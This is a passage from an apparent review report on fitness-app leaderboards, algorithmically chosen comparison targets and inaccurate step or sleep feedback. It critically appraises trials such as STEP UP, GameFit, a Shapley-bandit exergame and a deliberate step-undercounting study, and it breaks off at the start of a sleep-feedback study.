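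Without the lottery, people who saw the 50th percentile reached the goal on 30% of days and those who saw the 75th reached it on 27%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the lottery, the figures were 45% and 38%. Patel and colleagues concluded that the 50th percentile with the lottery worked best, because that group did significantly better than the group that saw the 75th percentile without the lottery. But those groups differed in both the lottery and the percentile, so the result doesn't show that the lower percentile helped. Every group received some feedback, so the trial also can't show whether comparison was better than no comparison.

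In *Framing Social Comparison Feedback With Financial Incentives for Physical Activity Promotion*, Hoffer, Volpp and colleagues (2019) then offered the lottery to everyone. Teams of four entered it if they averaged at least 7,000 steps a day. The researchers again varied the percentile, and also whether the feedback used all seven days of the week or only the best five.

When all seven days counted, people who saw the 50th percentile reached the goal on 47% of days and those who saw the 75th on 38%, much as in the earlier trial. When only the best five days counted, those who saw the 75th percentile did better, at 47% compared with 40%. None of the differences were significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The two trials provide little evidence that a target at the 75th percentile discourages people more than one at the 50th, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

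Both trials gave feedback about the team, which may be easier to take than a message that ranks one person but could also make a slow walker feel guilty about letting colleagues down. The published summaries report how often people reached their step goals and do not mention mood.

### STEP UP

The STEP UP trial compared competition with two friendlier approaches. In *Effectiveness of Behaviorally Designed Gamification Interventions With Social Incentives*, Patel, Small and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 602 overweight or obese US employees of the consulting firm Deloitte to a control group or one of three versions of a game. The game lasted 24 weeks, and the researchers tracked steps for another 12.

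Chen, Changolkar and colleagues (2020) describe the three versions in *Association between behavioral phenotypes and response to a physical activity intervention*. People in the competition group competed in threes and received a weekly leaderboard by email. In the support group, each person chose a friend or relative who received weekly progress reports and encouraged them. People in the collaboration group also played in threes, but one member's steps represented the team each day.

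All three groups that played the game became more active than the control group. The competition group gained the most, at 920 steps a day, according to *STEP UP*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's Acceleration Lab. Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre, reported that the competition group was also the only one to keep its higher activity after the game ended. Some of the gain may have come from the game's points and levels, which all three versions used but the control group lacked.

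Chen and colleagues later looked for differences between kinds of people. They used a statistical method that sorts people by their answers to questionnaires and their usual activity, without looking at how they responded to the game. It produced three types:

- The 328 most outgoing and motivated people gained 945 steps with competition. Their gains from support and collaboration were smaller and not significant. Once the game ended, they had no significant gain from any version.
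- The 121 least active and least sociable people, who usually walked about 5,400 steps, gained between 1,100 and 1,200 with any of the three versions. They kept most of the gain after the game ended.
- The remaining 153 people were less motivated, slept worse and scored highest on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and become upset. They had no significant gain from any version.

The second type is the most like Ruth, and the results are consistent with the Fitbit study's finding that inactive people can do well on a leaderboard. But people of this type did just as well with a supportive friend, so the ranking itself may not have been what helped them. Each version had only about 30 of them, too few to detect small differences.

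People of the third type may be the most likely to find a leaderboard upsetting. With competition, they walked an estimated 466 more steps than the control group, but the data are compatible with anything from 348 fewer to 1,280 more. The researchers gave people a standard depression questionnaire when they enrolled, but the results reported at the end of the game are about steps, so the trial can't show whether competition made these people feel worse.

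Competition's advantage is less clear in later trials. *Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification* tested the same three designs for a year with 361 adults who had diabetes. Competition added 606 steps a day and support added 503, but the difference between them was small given the margins of error. Collaboration had no significant effect. In *Harnessing technology and gamification to increase adult physical activity*, people in a 12-week team competition averaged 7,988 steps, compared with 7,041 for people who had only the technology. The difference was not significant after adjustment, and it disappeared in the 40 weeks after the competition ended.

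### More exercise, more stress

A trial that counts only steps cannot rule out distress, because people may exercise more and feel worse at the same time. Researchers found this combination in *The Dark Side of Gamification*, an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance. Gamification means using game elements, such as points and levels, outside games. The researchers randomly assigned 330 adults to one of three fitness apps for four weeks. One app had no game elements, GameFit had points, challenges and a leaderboard, and ExploreFit had points and levels but focused on goals that users set for themselves.

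At the end, the researchers scored each outcome from 0 to 100. Average stress was 56 with GameFit, 27 with the plain app and 28 with ExploreFit. GameFit users also had more hostile or otherwise negative interactions with other users. Yet they stuck to their exercise better than users of the plain app, scoring 53 compared with 35, so GameFit would have looked like a success in a trial that measured only exercise. ExploreFit users scored 56 for exercise, so the extra stress does not seem to have been necessary for people to be more active.

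The extra stress counts as a harm shown by experiment under this report's definition, though the evidence has weaknesses. The researchers measured stress only once, using their own ten-item scale about fitness app use. In one part of the paper, they list competing with friends as a feature of both game apps, so it is less clear what ExploreFit users saw. One table has identical standard errors for five different outcomes, which is very unlikely to be correct. According to the abstract, competition caused women more stress than men, but the difference was not significant in a direct comparison. The main results do not separate fitter from less fit users, so it is unclear whether the stress fell mostly on people near the bottom of the leaderboard.

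Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the Outcomes of Social Gamification*, ran a longer experiment in which 541 people in China used one of six versions of a fitness app for nine weeks. The versions combined competition and cooperation in different ways. The researchers measured engagement with the game and step counts, and found that the two did not always go together. They recommend a version in which people cooperate within a team while competing both as individuals and against other teams. Neither main outcome was mood or stress, and engagement is not the same as wellbeing, since someone who anxiously checks their rank every hour is also engaged.

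Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,019 university students who had used leaderboards and asked them about stress. Students who looked at leaderboards more often reported slightly less stress over the past month (a standardised association of −0.12). They also exercised more, and once the researchers took exercise into account, the link between leaderboards and stress disappeared. The students were surveyed only once, so the results fit two explanations. Leaderboards may have encouraged students to exercise and so reduced their stress, or students under less stress may have had more time for both exercise and leaderboards.

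The survey does not necessarily contradict the GameFit experiment, because Wang and colleagues asked about stress in life generally, while the GameFit researchers asked about stress from using the app. Ruth might feel tense every time she sees her rank and still be calmer over the month because she is walking more.

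## Can an algorithm choose whom each user is compared with?

A leaderboard follows the same rules for everyone, but it helps some people and harms others. An app could instead choose comparison targets for each user, so that Ruth sees more people who encourage her and fewer who discourage her. Arigo, Brown and colleagues (2020) argued for this kind of matching in *Social Comparison Features in Physical Activity Promotion Apps*. People differ in how much they compare themselves with others, a trait psychologists call social comparison orientation. Someone with a strong orientation may do it whenever an app has a message board, while someone with a weak one may do it only when prompted, for instance by a leaderboard, and may not benefit. Apps might therefore work better if they steered people towards the social features that suit them, and the least interested away from comparison.

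The simplest way to find out which comparisons suit a user is to ask. Zhu and colleagues describe two earlier systems that relied on stated preferences, one by Mollee and Klein and one called Active2Gether. According to the paper *Active2Gether*, users of that system saw the group's average activity next to their own, and a ranking based on steps over the past seven days. The system looked up users' Facebook friends and tried to include them in the ranking to make the comparison more relevant.

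People who are asked to choose their own comparison don't always pick the one that helps them. In the second study in Arigo's 2023 paper, students picked one of four profiles each day. They most often chose someone 10% behind them (21% of days), and their motivation then barely changed (+0.02 on a five-point scale). They chose someone 20% behind half as often, although their motivation then rose by 0.21. These differences are small and uncertain, but they give some reason to track how people react as well as ask what they like. Zhu and colleagues built an algorithm to track people's reactions.

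### Nine random days, then twelve chosen ones

Zhu and colleagues' trial lasted 21 days, and Arigo's second study covers the first nine. The bandit algorithm had three arms. Each arm used a different method to set the step counts of the day's four artificial profiles, based on the student's steps the day before. The table shows what a student who had walked 6,000 steps would see under each arm. The last two columns give the average results for the first nine days.

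| Arm | Profiles after a 6,000-step day | Change in motivation | Steps per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All below (10–40%) | 5,400, 4,800, 4,200, 3,600 | +0.04 | 6,573 |
| Mixed (within 20% either way) | 4,800, 5,400, 6,600, 7,200 | +0.12 | 6,021 |
| All above (10–40%) | 6,600, 7,200, 7,800, 8,400 | +0.11 | 6,556 |

The app also shifted each figure by up to 2%, to make it harder for students to guess the aim of the study.

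For the first nine days, the app picked the arms at random, and students saw each arm on about three days. For the remaining twelve days, a randomly chosen half of the students saw the arm that the algorithm predicted would work best for them. The other half continued without personalisation as a control group.

The algorithm judged each arm by a reward based half on steps and half on the change in motivation. These measures can conflict. In the first nine days, the mixed arm had the largest rise in motivation but the fewest steps. On average, the "all above" arm was within 0.01 points of the best arm on motivation and within 17 steps of the best on walking, so an app that showed fitter people to everyone would probably have done about as well as any other fixed choice. Personalisation could improve on that simple rule only by finding the individuals who differed from the average.

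Three days per arm is very little to go on. Suppose Ruth walks 300 more steps on days when she sees less active people than on days when she sees fitter ones, and that her daily steps also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 2,000. (That means roughly two-thirds of her days fall within 2,000 steps of her average.) The difference between two three-day averages then has a standard deviation of:

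2,000 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 1,633 steps

A real difference of 300 steps is hard to detect in that much noise. After three days with each arm, the better one would have the higher average only 57% of the time. The app would need about 146 days with each arm to identify the better one 90% of the time. Motivation ratings may be less noisy than steps, and an algorithm can use data from other users, but neither solves the basic problem. Users may also not have much of a fixed preference for the app to learn, since students' reactions in the 2023 studies varied far more from day to day than from one student to another.

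### What the trial found

Zhu and colleagues enrolled 53 people and analysed data from 48. Personalisation had no significant effect on steps.

The result for motivation looked better at first, with a p-value of 0.0038, meaning that chance alone would produce a gain at least as large about four times in a thousand. When the researchers adjusted for demographic differences between participants, the p-value rose to 0.17, or about one in six. With 48 people in two groups, random assignment can easily leave one group with more women or more older students, and a difference that was there from the start can then be mistaken for an effect of personalisation. Alternatively, the extra variables may just have made an already rough estimate rougher. Either way, the trial doesn't establish that personalisation raised motivation.

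These figures may leave out people whom the profiles discouraged. According to Arigo's paper, 119 students expressed interest and 66 of them did not complete the required days, though many of the 66 may have lost interest before they saw a profile. Fitbit's server also failed to sync properly for three days during data collection, so students saw an old step count presented as yesterday's, and the app built the profiles around the wrong number.

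The algorithm's choices came to correlate negatively with people's stated preferences, so those who said they liked to look at fitter users tended to be shown less active ones, and vice versa. People may be poor judges of what motivates them, as the popularity of the profile 10% behind suggests. Alternatively, the algorithm may have been mostly following noise, with the negative correlation arising by chance, which can happen in a group this small. The trial can't distinguish between the two. If the second explanation is right, an app could show fitter people every day to someone who had asked not to see them, based on three good days. That harm is hypothesised, since nobody checked how the people with mismatched profiles felt.

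Students in the personalised group also became more consistent in their choices, reaching 36% on the researchers' measure, compared with 9% in the control group. Part of the rise came from the algorithm narrowing the options, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the algorithm had discovered what people wanted. If the app shows Ruth four people who all walked further than she did, she will pick someone fitter whatever her preference.

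### The personalisation paradox

This last result is an example of what Zhu and colleagues call the personalisation paradox. In *The Personalization Paradox*, Ontañón and Zhu (2021) trace the term to a 2015 article by Jarno Koponen, who pointed out that personalisation is supposed to follow people's interests but also shapes their choices. (Some researchers use the same term for the way personalised services can make people feel that their privacy is at risk.) Ontañón and Zhu argue that the two steps of personalisation, modelling the user and adapting to them, work against each other, because an accurate model needs data from conditions that don't push the person in any direction, and adaptation changes those conditions. They describe two forms of the problem, feedback loops and moving targets.

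In a feedback loop, the app's earlier decisions produce the data that seem to confirm them. If an app treats Ruth's clicks as her preferences and shows her only fitter people, it will record that she clicks on fitter people. Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid the crudest version of this by using a user model that predicted how much a person would do under each arm, instead of relying on which profile the person clicked.

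A loop can still form, because an algorithm that settles on one type of comparison stops collecting data on the others. Suppose that in the first nine days, Ruth averaged 6,600 steps on the three days she saw fitter people, which were sunny, and 6,000 on the three days she saw less active people. A simple algorithm that compares averages now shows her fitter people every day. If this badly discourages her and she walks only 5,500 steps a day, the average for fitter people falls below 6,000 after four more days and the algorithm switches. If it only mildly discourages her and she walks 5,900, the switch takes 19 days, which is longer than the whole personalised phase of the trial. This kind of algorithm can therefore take much longer to correct a small mistake than a large one.

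The motivation half of the reward may not help either. Students rated their motivation from 1 to 5 before and after viewing a profile, and the algorithm used the change. A student who starts at 1 can't record a drop, so the algorithm gets no signal if the profiles make her feel worse.

A user's response to comparison can change over time. Ruth might start out eager and find fitter people inspiring, then have a bad month in which the same people make her feel hopeless. The app's model would still be based on how she responded when she was eager. In the example above, the app would take nearly three weeks to detect a mild change. An algorithm with a year of old data would take far longer, because each new day would count for less.

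Adapting the comparisons can also change how a user responds to them. Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025) return to this app in *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* and criticise its assumption that reactions measured in one setting will hold in another. The algorithm measures a person's reactions while all three kinds of comparison are equally likely, then moves the person into a setting where one kind dominates. Someone who enjoyed seeing a less active person every third day may not feel the same when everyone around her is less active. Ontañón and Zhu similarly ask whether a user who becomes more active will start to compare herself with fitter people more often, and they say psychology has no definite answer.

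The app also set each profile as a percentage of the user's own steps the day before, so someone who treated the comparison as a race could never catch up, however far she walked. If Ruth walked 6,000 steps and saw a leader on 8,400, she might push herself to 8,400 the next day. The "all above" arm would then show her profiles of 9,240 to 11,760 steps.

Both routes to lasting discouragement are hypotheses based on how such algorithms work, and nobody has shown that a real user became stuck in this way. However, Zhu, Sanches and colleagues conclude that people who are sensitive to changes in their social surroundings are at particular risk of being misclassified by the algorithm. A bad choice of comparison target would presumably also hurt these people most.

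In the same paper, the team chose its algorithm by testing several versions on simulated users, because it wasn't practical to try them all on real ones. The simulation was built from an existing set of Fitbit step counts. It reproduced how daily steps rise and fall, but did not test how real people might react to an algorithm that adapts to them.

The team tried to protect the user model by leaving out competition and goals, which might have pushed people towards upward comparison and hidden their natural preferences. Ontañón and Zhu accept that this may have made the app much less motivating. The lack of an effect on steps may therefore reflect the app's plainness as well as the quality of the algorithm's choices. Designers could learn people's preferences in a neutral app and add the motivating features later, but it is unclear whether those preferences would still hold once the features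 were added.

### One choice for two people

So far the algorithm has had to suit only one user, but in a group, one decision can affect several people who want different things. Gray, Villareale and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fairness in Adaptive Social Exergames via Shapley Bandits*, studied this with a version of the app in which each team had two real users and an artificial one whose steps the algorithm controlled.

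Suppose Ruth has walked 6,000 steps and her colleague Anna has walked 9,000. They see each other's totals, which the algorithm can't change, but it can set the total of a third, artificial teammate. In an early version of this set-up, described in Arigo's 2023 paper, that total can be 20% above the higher of the two (10,800 steps), between them, or 20% below the lower (4,800).

Anna likes to chase someone and Ruth doesn't. In this invented example, the algorithm predicts the following changes in steps:

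| Third teammate | Anna | Ruth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both | +800 | −300 | +500 |
| Between them | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| Below both | −100 | +400 | +300 |

An algorithm that maximises the total puts the teammate above both. The numbers are the same the next day, so it makes the same choice, and Anna gets what suits her every day while Ruth never does. Gray and colleagues call this the greedy bandit problem. It can occur even when everyone reacts equally strongly. In a larger group where 60% of people like a setting and 40% dislike it, the algorithm can favour the 60% every time.

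To look for the problem in real data, Gray and colleagues compared how much each person walked with how often the algorithm suited them. They ranked users by average daily steps, which they called effort, and by the number of days on which users got the comparison targets that the algorithm rated best for them, which they called treatment. Disparity is the difference between the two percentile ranks:

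disparity = effort percentile − treatment percentile

The score runs from −1, for someone who walked least and got the best treatment, to +1, for someone who walked most and got the worst. A person who walked more than 80% of users but got better treatment than only 30% would score 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

In an earlier 21-day study with 53 people, users with higher disparity missed more daily sessions. Gray and colleagues take this as evidence that people disengage when the algorithm serves them poorly. However, the correlation was only 0.16, and with so few people the data fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so there may be no link at all.

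The definition also assumes that people deserve attention in proportion to how much they walk. If Ruth is in the bottom tenth of users for both steps and treatment, her disparity is zero, so by this measure nothing is wrong, even though the algorithm almost never gives her what suits her. This seems the wrong way round for a health app, because inactive people have the most to gain from moving more. Gray and colleagues take their idea from research on fairness at work, which holds that people who put more into a group expect to get more out of it and react badly if they don't. That may be true of a team game, but it is a less obvious principle for deciding who gets help to exercise.

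### The Shapley bandit

Gray and colleagues address this with an algorithm that tracks whose turn it is. The algorithm needs a running estimate of what each person contributes, for which they used the Shapley value, a method from economics for dividing the results of joint work.

People in a group influence each other, which makes their individual contributions hard to separate. If Ruth would walk 6,000 steps alone and Anna 9,000, but together they walk 16,000 because each spurs the other on, the extra 1,000 can't be credited to either of them alone. A person's Shapley value is the average number of steps they add on joining the group, taken over every possible order in which its members could join. Ruth adds 6,000 steps if she joins first and 16,000 − 9,000 = 7,000 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is 6,500. Anna's is 9,500.

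For a group N of n people, where v(S) is what a smaller group S achieves, the general formula for person i is:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every smaller group S that doesn't include person i. The term in square brackets is what the person adds to that group, and the factorials count the joining orders in which that happens. This is the only method that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, interchangeable people get equal shares, a person who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and a person's shares from separate rounds add up to their share for the whole game.

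In practice the researchers could not use most of this. They never saw Anna walk with and without Ruth on the same day, so they could not measure what a smaller group would have achieved. They assumed instead that a group's output is the sum of its members' steps. Under that assumption Ruth adds exactly 6,000 steps whoever joined before her, so her Shapley value is her own step count. The calculation then leaves out the effect people have on one another, which is what makes the method interesting, and the algorithm gives each person weight in proportion to their steps.

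The algorithm calculates each player's share of the total steps so far. It also counts how many times it has chosen each player's best arm, and calculates each player's share of that total. A player's Shapley disparity is the absolute difference between the two shares. At each decision, the algorithm favours whichever player would leave the smallest sum of disparities, using the arm it currently estimates is best for them. In 1% of decisions, it instead picks an arm at random to keep learning.

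Gray and colleagues give an example with two players after nine rounds. Player 1 has 27,500 steps and the algorithm has favoured them five times. Player 2 has 32,800 steps and has had four turns. Player 1 therefore has 27,500 ÷ 60,300 = 0.456 of the steps and 5 ÷ 9 = 0.556 of the turns, a gap of 0.1. Player 2 has 0.544 of the steps and 0.444 of the turns, which is also a gap of 0.1. In round ten there are two possibilities:

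| Favour | Turns after round 10 | Player 1's gap | Player 2's gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 6 and 4 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.288 |
| Player 2 | 5 and 5 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.088 |

The second sum is smaller, so the algorithm favours Player 2, who has walked more and had fewer turns.

Over many rounds, these two players would get about 46% and 54% of the turns, which is close to even because they walk similar amounts. If one player walked 4,000 steps a day and the other 12,000, the less active player would get only a quarter of the turns. That is still better than getting none, which can happen under the greedy algorithm. But the greedy algorithm may also favour the less active player if that player reacts more strongly, and then the Shapley bandit would give them fewer turns than the greedy algorithm would.

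Researchers have also studied algorithms of this kind in simulations. *Multiplayer Modeling via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) used virtual players to test an earlier algorithm for groups. Gray, Zhu and Ontañón (2023), in *Distribution Fairness in Multiplayer AI Using Shapley Constraints*, found that the Shapley bandit treated virtual players more evenly than the greedy one, though total performance was slightly lower. Such simulations can check that the arithmetic works as intended, but only studies with people can show whether users feel better treated or stay longer.

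### The Step Heroes trial

Gray and colleagues put the algorithm into Step Heroes, a phone game in which teams of three defend a forest. Players earn currency for their steps and use it to strengthen their characters. A blossom above each character grows with the player's step count, so teammates can see who has walked most. Once a day, each player also chooses one teammate's profile to read in full.

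The trial had 46 participants from a US university, 36 of them women. All said that physical activity was at least somewhat important to them. After three days of ordinary step counting, the researchers paired people who walked similar amounts and gave each pair an artificial teammate. Players were not told this, and most seem to have believed that their whole team was human. The researchers then randomly assigned the teams to a control version that set the artificial teammate's steps at random (14 people), the greedy bandit (14) or the Shapley bandit (18). People played for 21 days, and for the first nine both bandits only explored.

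| | Greedy bandit | Shapley bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily steps from baseline | +171 | −313 |
| Average motivation after a session | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Missed sessions | 26% | 25% |
| Correlation of disparity with missed sessions | 0.16 | −0.39 |

The control group walked 69 fewer steps than at baseline and had an average motivation of 1.32. None of the differences in steps were significant. Motivation was significantly higher with the Shapley bandit than in the control group (p = 0.011), but the two bandits did not differ significantly.

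The paper's main claim is that the Shapley bandit keeps more people taking part, described in the abstract as "better user retention". But the two bandits are almost identical on missed sessions, the direct measure of retention. They differ by one percentage point, or about 0.2 sessions per person over 21 sessions. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is not significant.

The researchers base the claim mainly on the two correlations. With the greedy bandit, people who got poor treatment for their effort missed slightly more sessions, as in the earlier study. With the Shapley bandit, the relation reversed, and they report that the change is statistically significant (p < 0.05). That p-value is hard to reproduce, because the standard test for a difference between two correlations, applied to groups of 14 and 18 people, gives about 0.15. The true uncertainty is probably larger,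 since people on the same team affected each other and the trial compared only seven teams with nine.

Even a solid reversal would be hard to interpret. If fair treatment stopped neglect from driving people away, the correlation should move towards zero, but a correlation of −0.39 means that people with the worst treatment for their effort tended to be the most reliable players. The most likely reason is that effort is part of the disparity score, and people who walk a lot may also be the ones who remember to log in. The trial was too small to tell whether the Shapley bandit helps.

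Participants' written comments were consistent with the motivation scores. In the Shapley group, 42% described a positive effect on their motivation, compared with 27% in the greedy group. On a scale from 0 to 4, the Shapley group also gave slightly higher ratings for happiness with their team (2.4 compared with 2.2) and motivation to log in (2.3 compared with 2.1).

In its analysis of the comments, the paper reports that 69% of people in the greedy group described a "negative impact" on their motivation, compared with 42% in the Shapley group, but the 69% probably noticed little or no effect. The codes that the researchers used to sort the comments were "yes", "no effect" and "sometimes", with no category for a negative effect. The only example under "no effect" comes from a player who sometimes felt encouraged to do more and at other times found that the numbers had little impact. In the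 matching passage about activity levels, the paper describes the equivalent group as reporting "no impact". The 69% figure therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a greedy algorithm demotivates most of its users.

The comments give some idea of how players felt. One who was ill was relieved to see teammates with equally low counts. Another, whose teammates walked about as much, wrote "I feel less bad about how many steps I take". A third found it a little frustrating to be ahead of the team the whole time. Several felt no connection to teammates they knew almost nothing about except a step count. The algorithm had little to work with, since it could adjust only a stranger's step count.

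### Later trials

Researchers have since run other trials of personalised messages, goals and comparisons, but most did not test whether an algorithm picks comparison targets better than chance does. The 2025 study by Arigo and colleagues used personalised, adaptive profiles to test the identification/contrast model, so it shows how women reacted to such profiles but not whether personalised ones worked better than others.

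*Digital, Social Micro-Interventions to Promote Physical Activity Among Midlife Adults* (2024) has a design better suited to the question. Thirty adults with an average age of 51 answered four short surveys a day for a week. On the fourth and fifth days, each survey ended with one of three comparison messages, chosen at random, and on the last two days with one of three social support messages. Some messages raised motivation and activity above their levels in the first three days, though responses varied. People completed 93% of the surveys, so the method is practical. But with only eight surveys in the comparison phase, each person saw each comparison message fewer than three times on average. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm also had too little data per person.

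In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) had a bandit algorithm choose whether to use comparison at all. Their 54 participants, mostly students, received one motivational message a day for four weeks. The message could be a prompt to reflect on their progress, a description of the benefits of exercise, a warning about the downsides of inactivity, or a statement that many others in the group were meeting their goals. The algorithm took account of participants' ratings that day of their confidence, their outlook and how much they felt like comparing themselves with others. Its reward was how helpful they found the message.

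The researchers compared five ways to produce the messages, and each participant got all five in random order. People rated messages written by a language model as clearly more helpful than fixed templates. They did not rate messages as more helpful when the bandit chose the technique and the language model wrote the message than when the language model did both. In interviews, people said they valued messages that responded to what they had just written about their day. A person who has reported a bad night's sleep may care more that the message mentions it than which persuasive technique the app uses. Only 28 of the 93 people who enrolled completed the final questionnaire. The result is also only indirect evidence about discouragement, because helpfulness is different from mood or activity.

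It is also unclear whether an algorithm does better than users who choose for themselves. *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity*, a 2026 field study, compared the two approaches for step goals. People who set their own new goal gained 542 steps a day relative to matched users, and people whose goal was set by an algorithm gained 616, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing a goal is different from choosing whom to be compared with, but a similar trial of comparison targets would be easy to run and would test the case for using an algorithm.

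*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned longer trial that will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks each. An algorithm will personalise activity suggestions for roughly half of them, but this trial, too, will not personalise comparison targets. Its length gives patients time to change while the algorithm is still learning about them, which twelve days of personalised profiles hardly did.

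## What happens when an app's numbers or targets do not fit the person?

Zhu and colleagues noticed when a server fault made the step counts in their trial wrong. Users often can't spot such errors, because a watch displays wrong and right numbers in the same way.

### Where mismatches come from

Some mismatches start with the sensor. A sleep laboratory records brain activity, eye movements and muscle activity, while a watch infers sleep mainly from movement and pulse. According to *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, wearables commonly recognise at least 95% of the time people spend asleep and agree with the laboratory more than 90% of the time. A device can achieve similar figures without ever detecting wakefulness. If Ruth spends eight hours in bed and sleeps for 90% of them, a device that labelled every minute as sleep would recognise all of her sleep and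 agree with the laboratory 90% of the time. Detecting wakefulness is harder, and wearables tend to record lying awake as light sleep.

They are also much worse at telling the stages of sleep apart. They correctly identify roughly 50% to 86% of the time people spend in a given stage, depending on the stage and the device. At 50%, a watch would miss 45 of Ruth's 90 minutes of deep sleep. The app would then show a shortage she didn't have, unless the watch also labelled some of her other sleep as deep.

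Trackers can miss exercise too. In *Can a Free Wearable Activity Tracker Change Behavior?*, a small older study, some participants were frustrated that their trackers did not register yoga, standing or some exercise machines.

Other mismatches come from formulas that assume everyone has the same body. Adams, Hurley and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, a trial of step goals, counted any minute with at least 100 steps as moderate or vigorous exercise, whoever was walking. Under that rule, someone for whom 80 steps a minute is hard work gets no credit for it. Some of the same researchers avoided the problem in a later trial, described in *The moderating impact of neighborhood walkability on mHealth interventions* (McEntee, Hurley and colleagues, 2023). They measured each participant's breathing on a treadmill at three speeds and set a personal threshold,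 which an ordinary app can't do.

An app may also have no record of a pregnancy, a disability or night shifts, and researchers often exclude people in these circumstances from their studies. Adams and colleagues excluded anyone who planned to become pregnant during the study, and McEntee and colleagues also excluded people with type 2 diabetes, heart failure or a past heart attack. The results therefore provide little evidence about some of the people for whom a standard target is most likely to be wrong.

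Designers can plan for a circumstance they know about. *A Pilot Randomised Controlled Trial of a Text Messaging Intervention*, which involved women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, set a target of 3,500 steps a day for the first ten weeks after birth, after which an algorithm began to adjust it.

Finally, a user model can go out of date. The Dutch app in *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity* set each user's goal once, based on their steps over the previous four weeks. A user who had been ill for most of those weeks would have had too low a goal for the whole study.

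### A watch that undercounted

To find out what a wrong number does to people, researchers can show people wrong numbers on purpose. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, gave adults on the US West Coast an Apple Watch for five weeks. They chose people who got most of their exercise from walking and had little experience of activity trackers. The watch showed no step count in the first week. For the other four, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

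- 41 people saw their accurate step count.
- 40 people saw a count that was 40% too low.
- 40 people saw a count that was 40% too high.
- 41 people saw their accurate count and also took a short online course about how they thought of their own activity.

Participants believed they were helping to develop more accurate trackers. A participant who walked 7,000 steps would see a count of 4,200 in the second group and 9,800 in the third.

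The researchers expected the false counts to change what they call the activity adequacy mindset, a person's belief about whether they are active enough to be healthy. Compared with accurate counts, the low counts lowered the score for this belief by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The table shows how other measures changed from the first week or the initial laboratory visit. The estimated differences come from a statistical model that adjusts for actual activity, so they don't exactly match the gap between the previous two columns.

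| Measure | Accurate count | Count 40% too low | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| Mental health (1–5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| High-fat food (frequency score) | −0.37 | +0.20 | +0.54 | 0.01 |
| Healthy produce (frequency score) | +0.38 | −0.21 | −0.56 | 0.005 |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.5 | 0.049 |
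| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +3.6 | 0.048 |
| Steps per day | +211 | 0 | none detected | 0.67 |

The differences in self-esteem, mental health and heart rate are each about 0.3 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. People who saw low counts also reported slightly more negative feelings, though this difference was borderline (p = 0.07). The low counts did not make people walk more, which is the benefit a demanding app might be meant to provide.

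Under this report's definition, the trial shows by experiment that undercounting harms people compared with accurate counting. However, Zahrt and colleagues planned the study as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. Apart from mindset, their main results compare the two groups on 17 outcomes. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference, and they found six, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. But all six depend on the same 41 people with accurate counts. If those people happened to have a good month, the other group would look worse on many measures at once.

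Blood pressure is the clearest example. It fell only in the group that saw accurate counts without taking the course, and that fall accounts for more than half of the gap in the table. It rose slightly in all the other groups, including the people who saw accurate counts and took the course (+1.3). The rise in heart rate is also hard to attribute to feeling inactive, because it was almost as large in people whose counts were too high (+3.6) as in those whose counts were too low. As with blood pressure, most of the gap in mental health comes from improvement with accurate counts. The decline with low counts was too small to distinguish from no change.

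The researchers also left 45 people out of the analysis. Thirty had not finished the study, two had become pregnant, and the rest had guessed what was going on or broken the rules, for example by comparing steps with friends. If low counts upset some people enough to make them quit, the results would understate the harm.

Step counts that were 40% too high made little difference to most outcomes, and did not make people feel more active than accurate counts did. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that 7,000 and 9,800 steps may seem similar because both are in the high thousands but below the familiar 10,000, while 4,200 seems low.

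If the researchers are right, an accurate count could also discourage someone who really walks 4,200 steps a day. Participants averaged about 7,000 steps a day before they saw any counts, compared with a US average of about 4,800. The researchers warn that accurate feedback may therefore do less for the average American. The trial can't show whether this happens, because no group went all five weeks without a step count.

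For these fairly active people, accurate counts seemed to help. Compared with their first week, they thought of themselves as more active, ate better and reported better mental health. But they rated their ability to manage everyday activities slightly lower. The researchers think being measured may have made them more aware of their limits. The study had no comparison group that went without counts, so some of these changes may reflect the passage of time or taking part in the study.

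The course consisted of three short videos and a reflection task. The videos explained that people's beliefs about their own activity can affect their health. Participants then listed things they had done in the past week that took physical effort, such as housework, and practised counting them as exercise. They did a shorter version of the task every day.

Compared with people who saw only accurate counts, people who took the course came to see their activity as more adequate, by 0.57 points. Their positive feelings held steady while the comparison group's declined (a difference of 0.23 points, p = 0.02). They also rated their everyday functioning higher, but they did not walk more. Because the course had just taught them that a positive outlook improves health, some may have given more positive answers without feeling much better.

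### False sleep scores

In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) tried a similar deception with sleep. They asked 54 self-described good sleepers to keep a sleep diary for two weeks. After the first week, each person received an email with a score that they believed an algorithm had calculated from the diary. The score was randomly assigned as either 92 out of 100, shown in green with a smiling face, or 22 out of 100, shown in red with an unhappy face.

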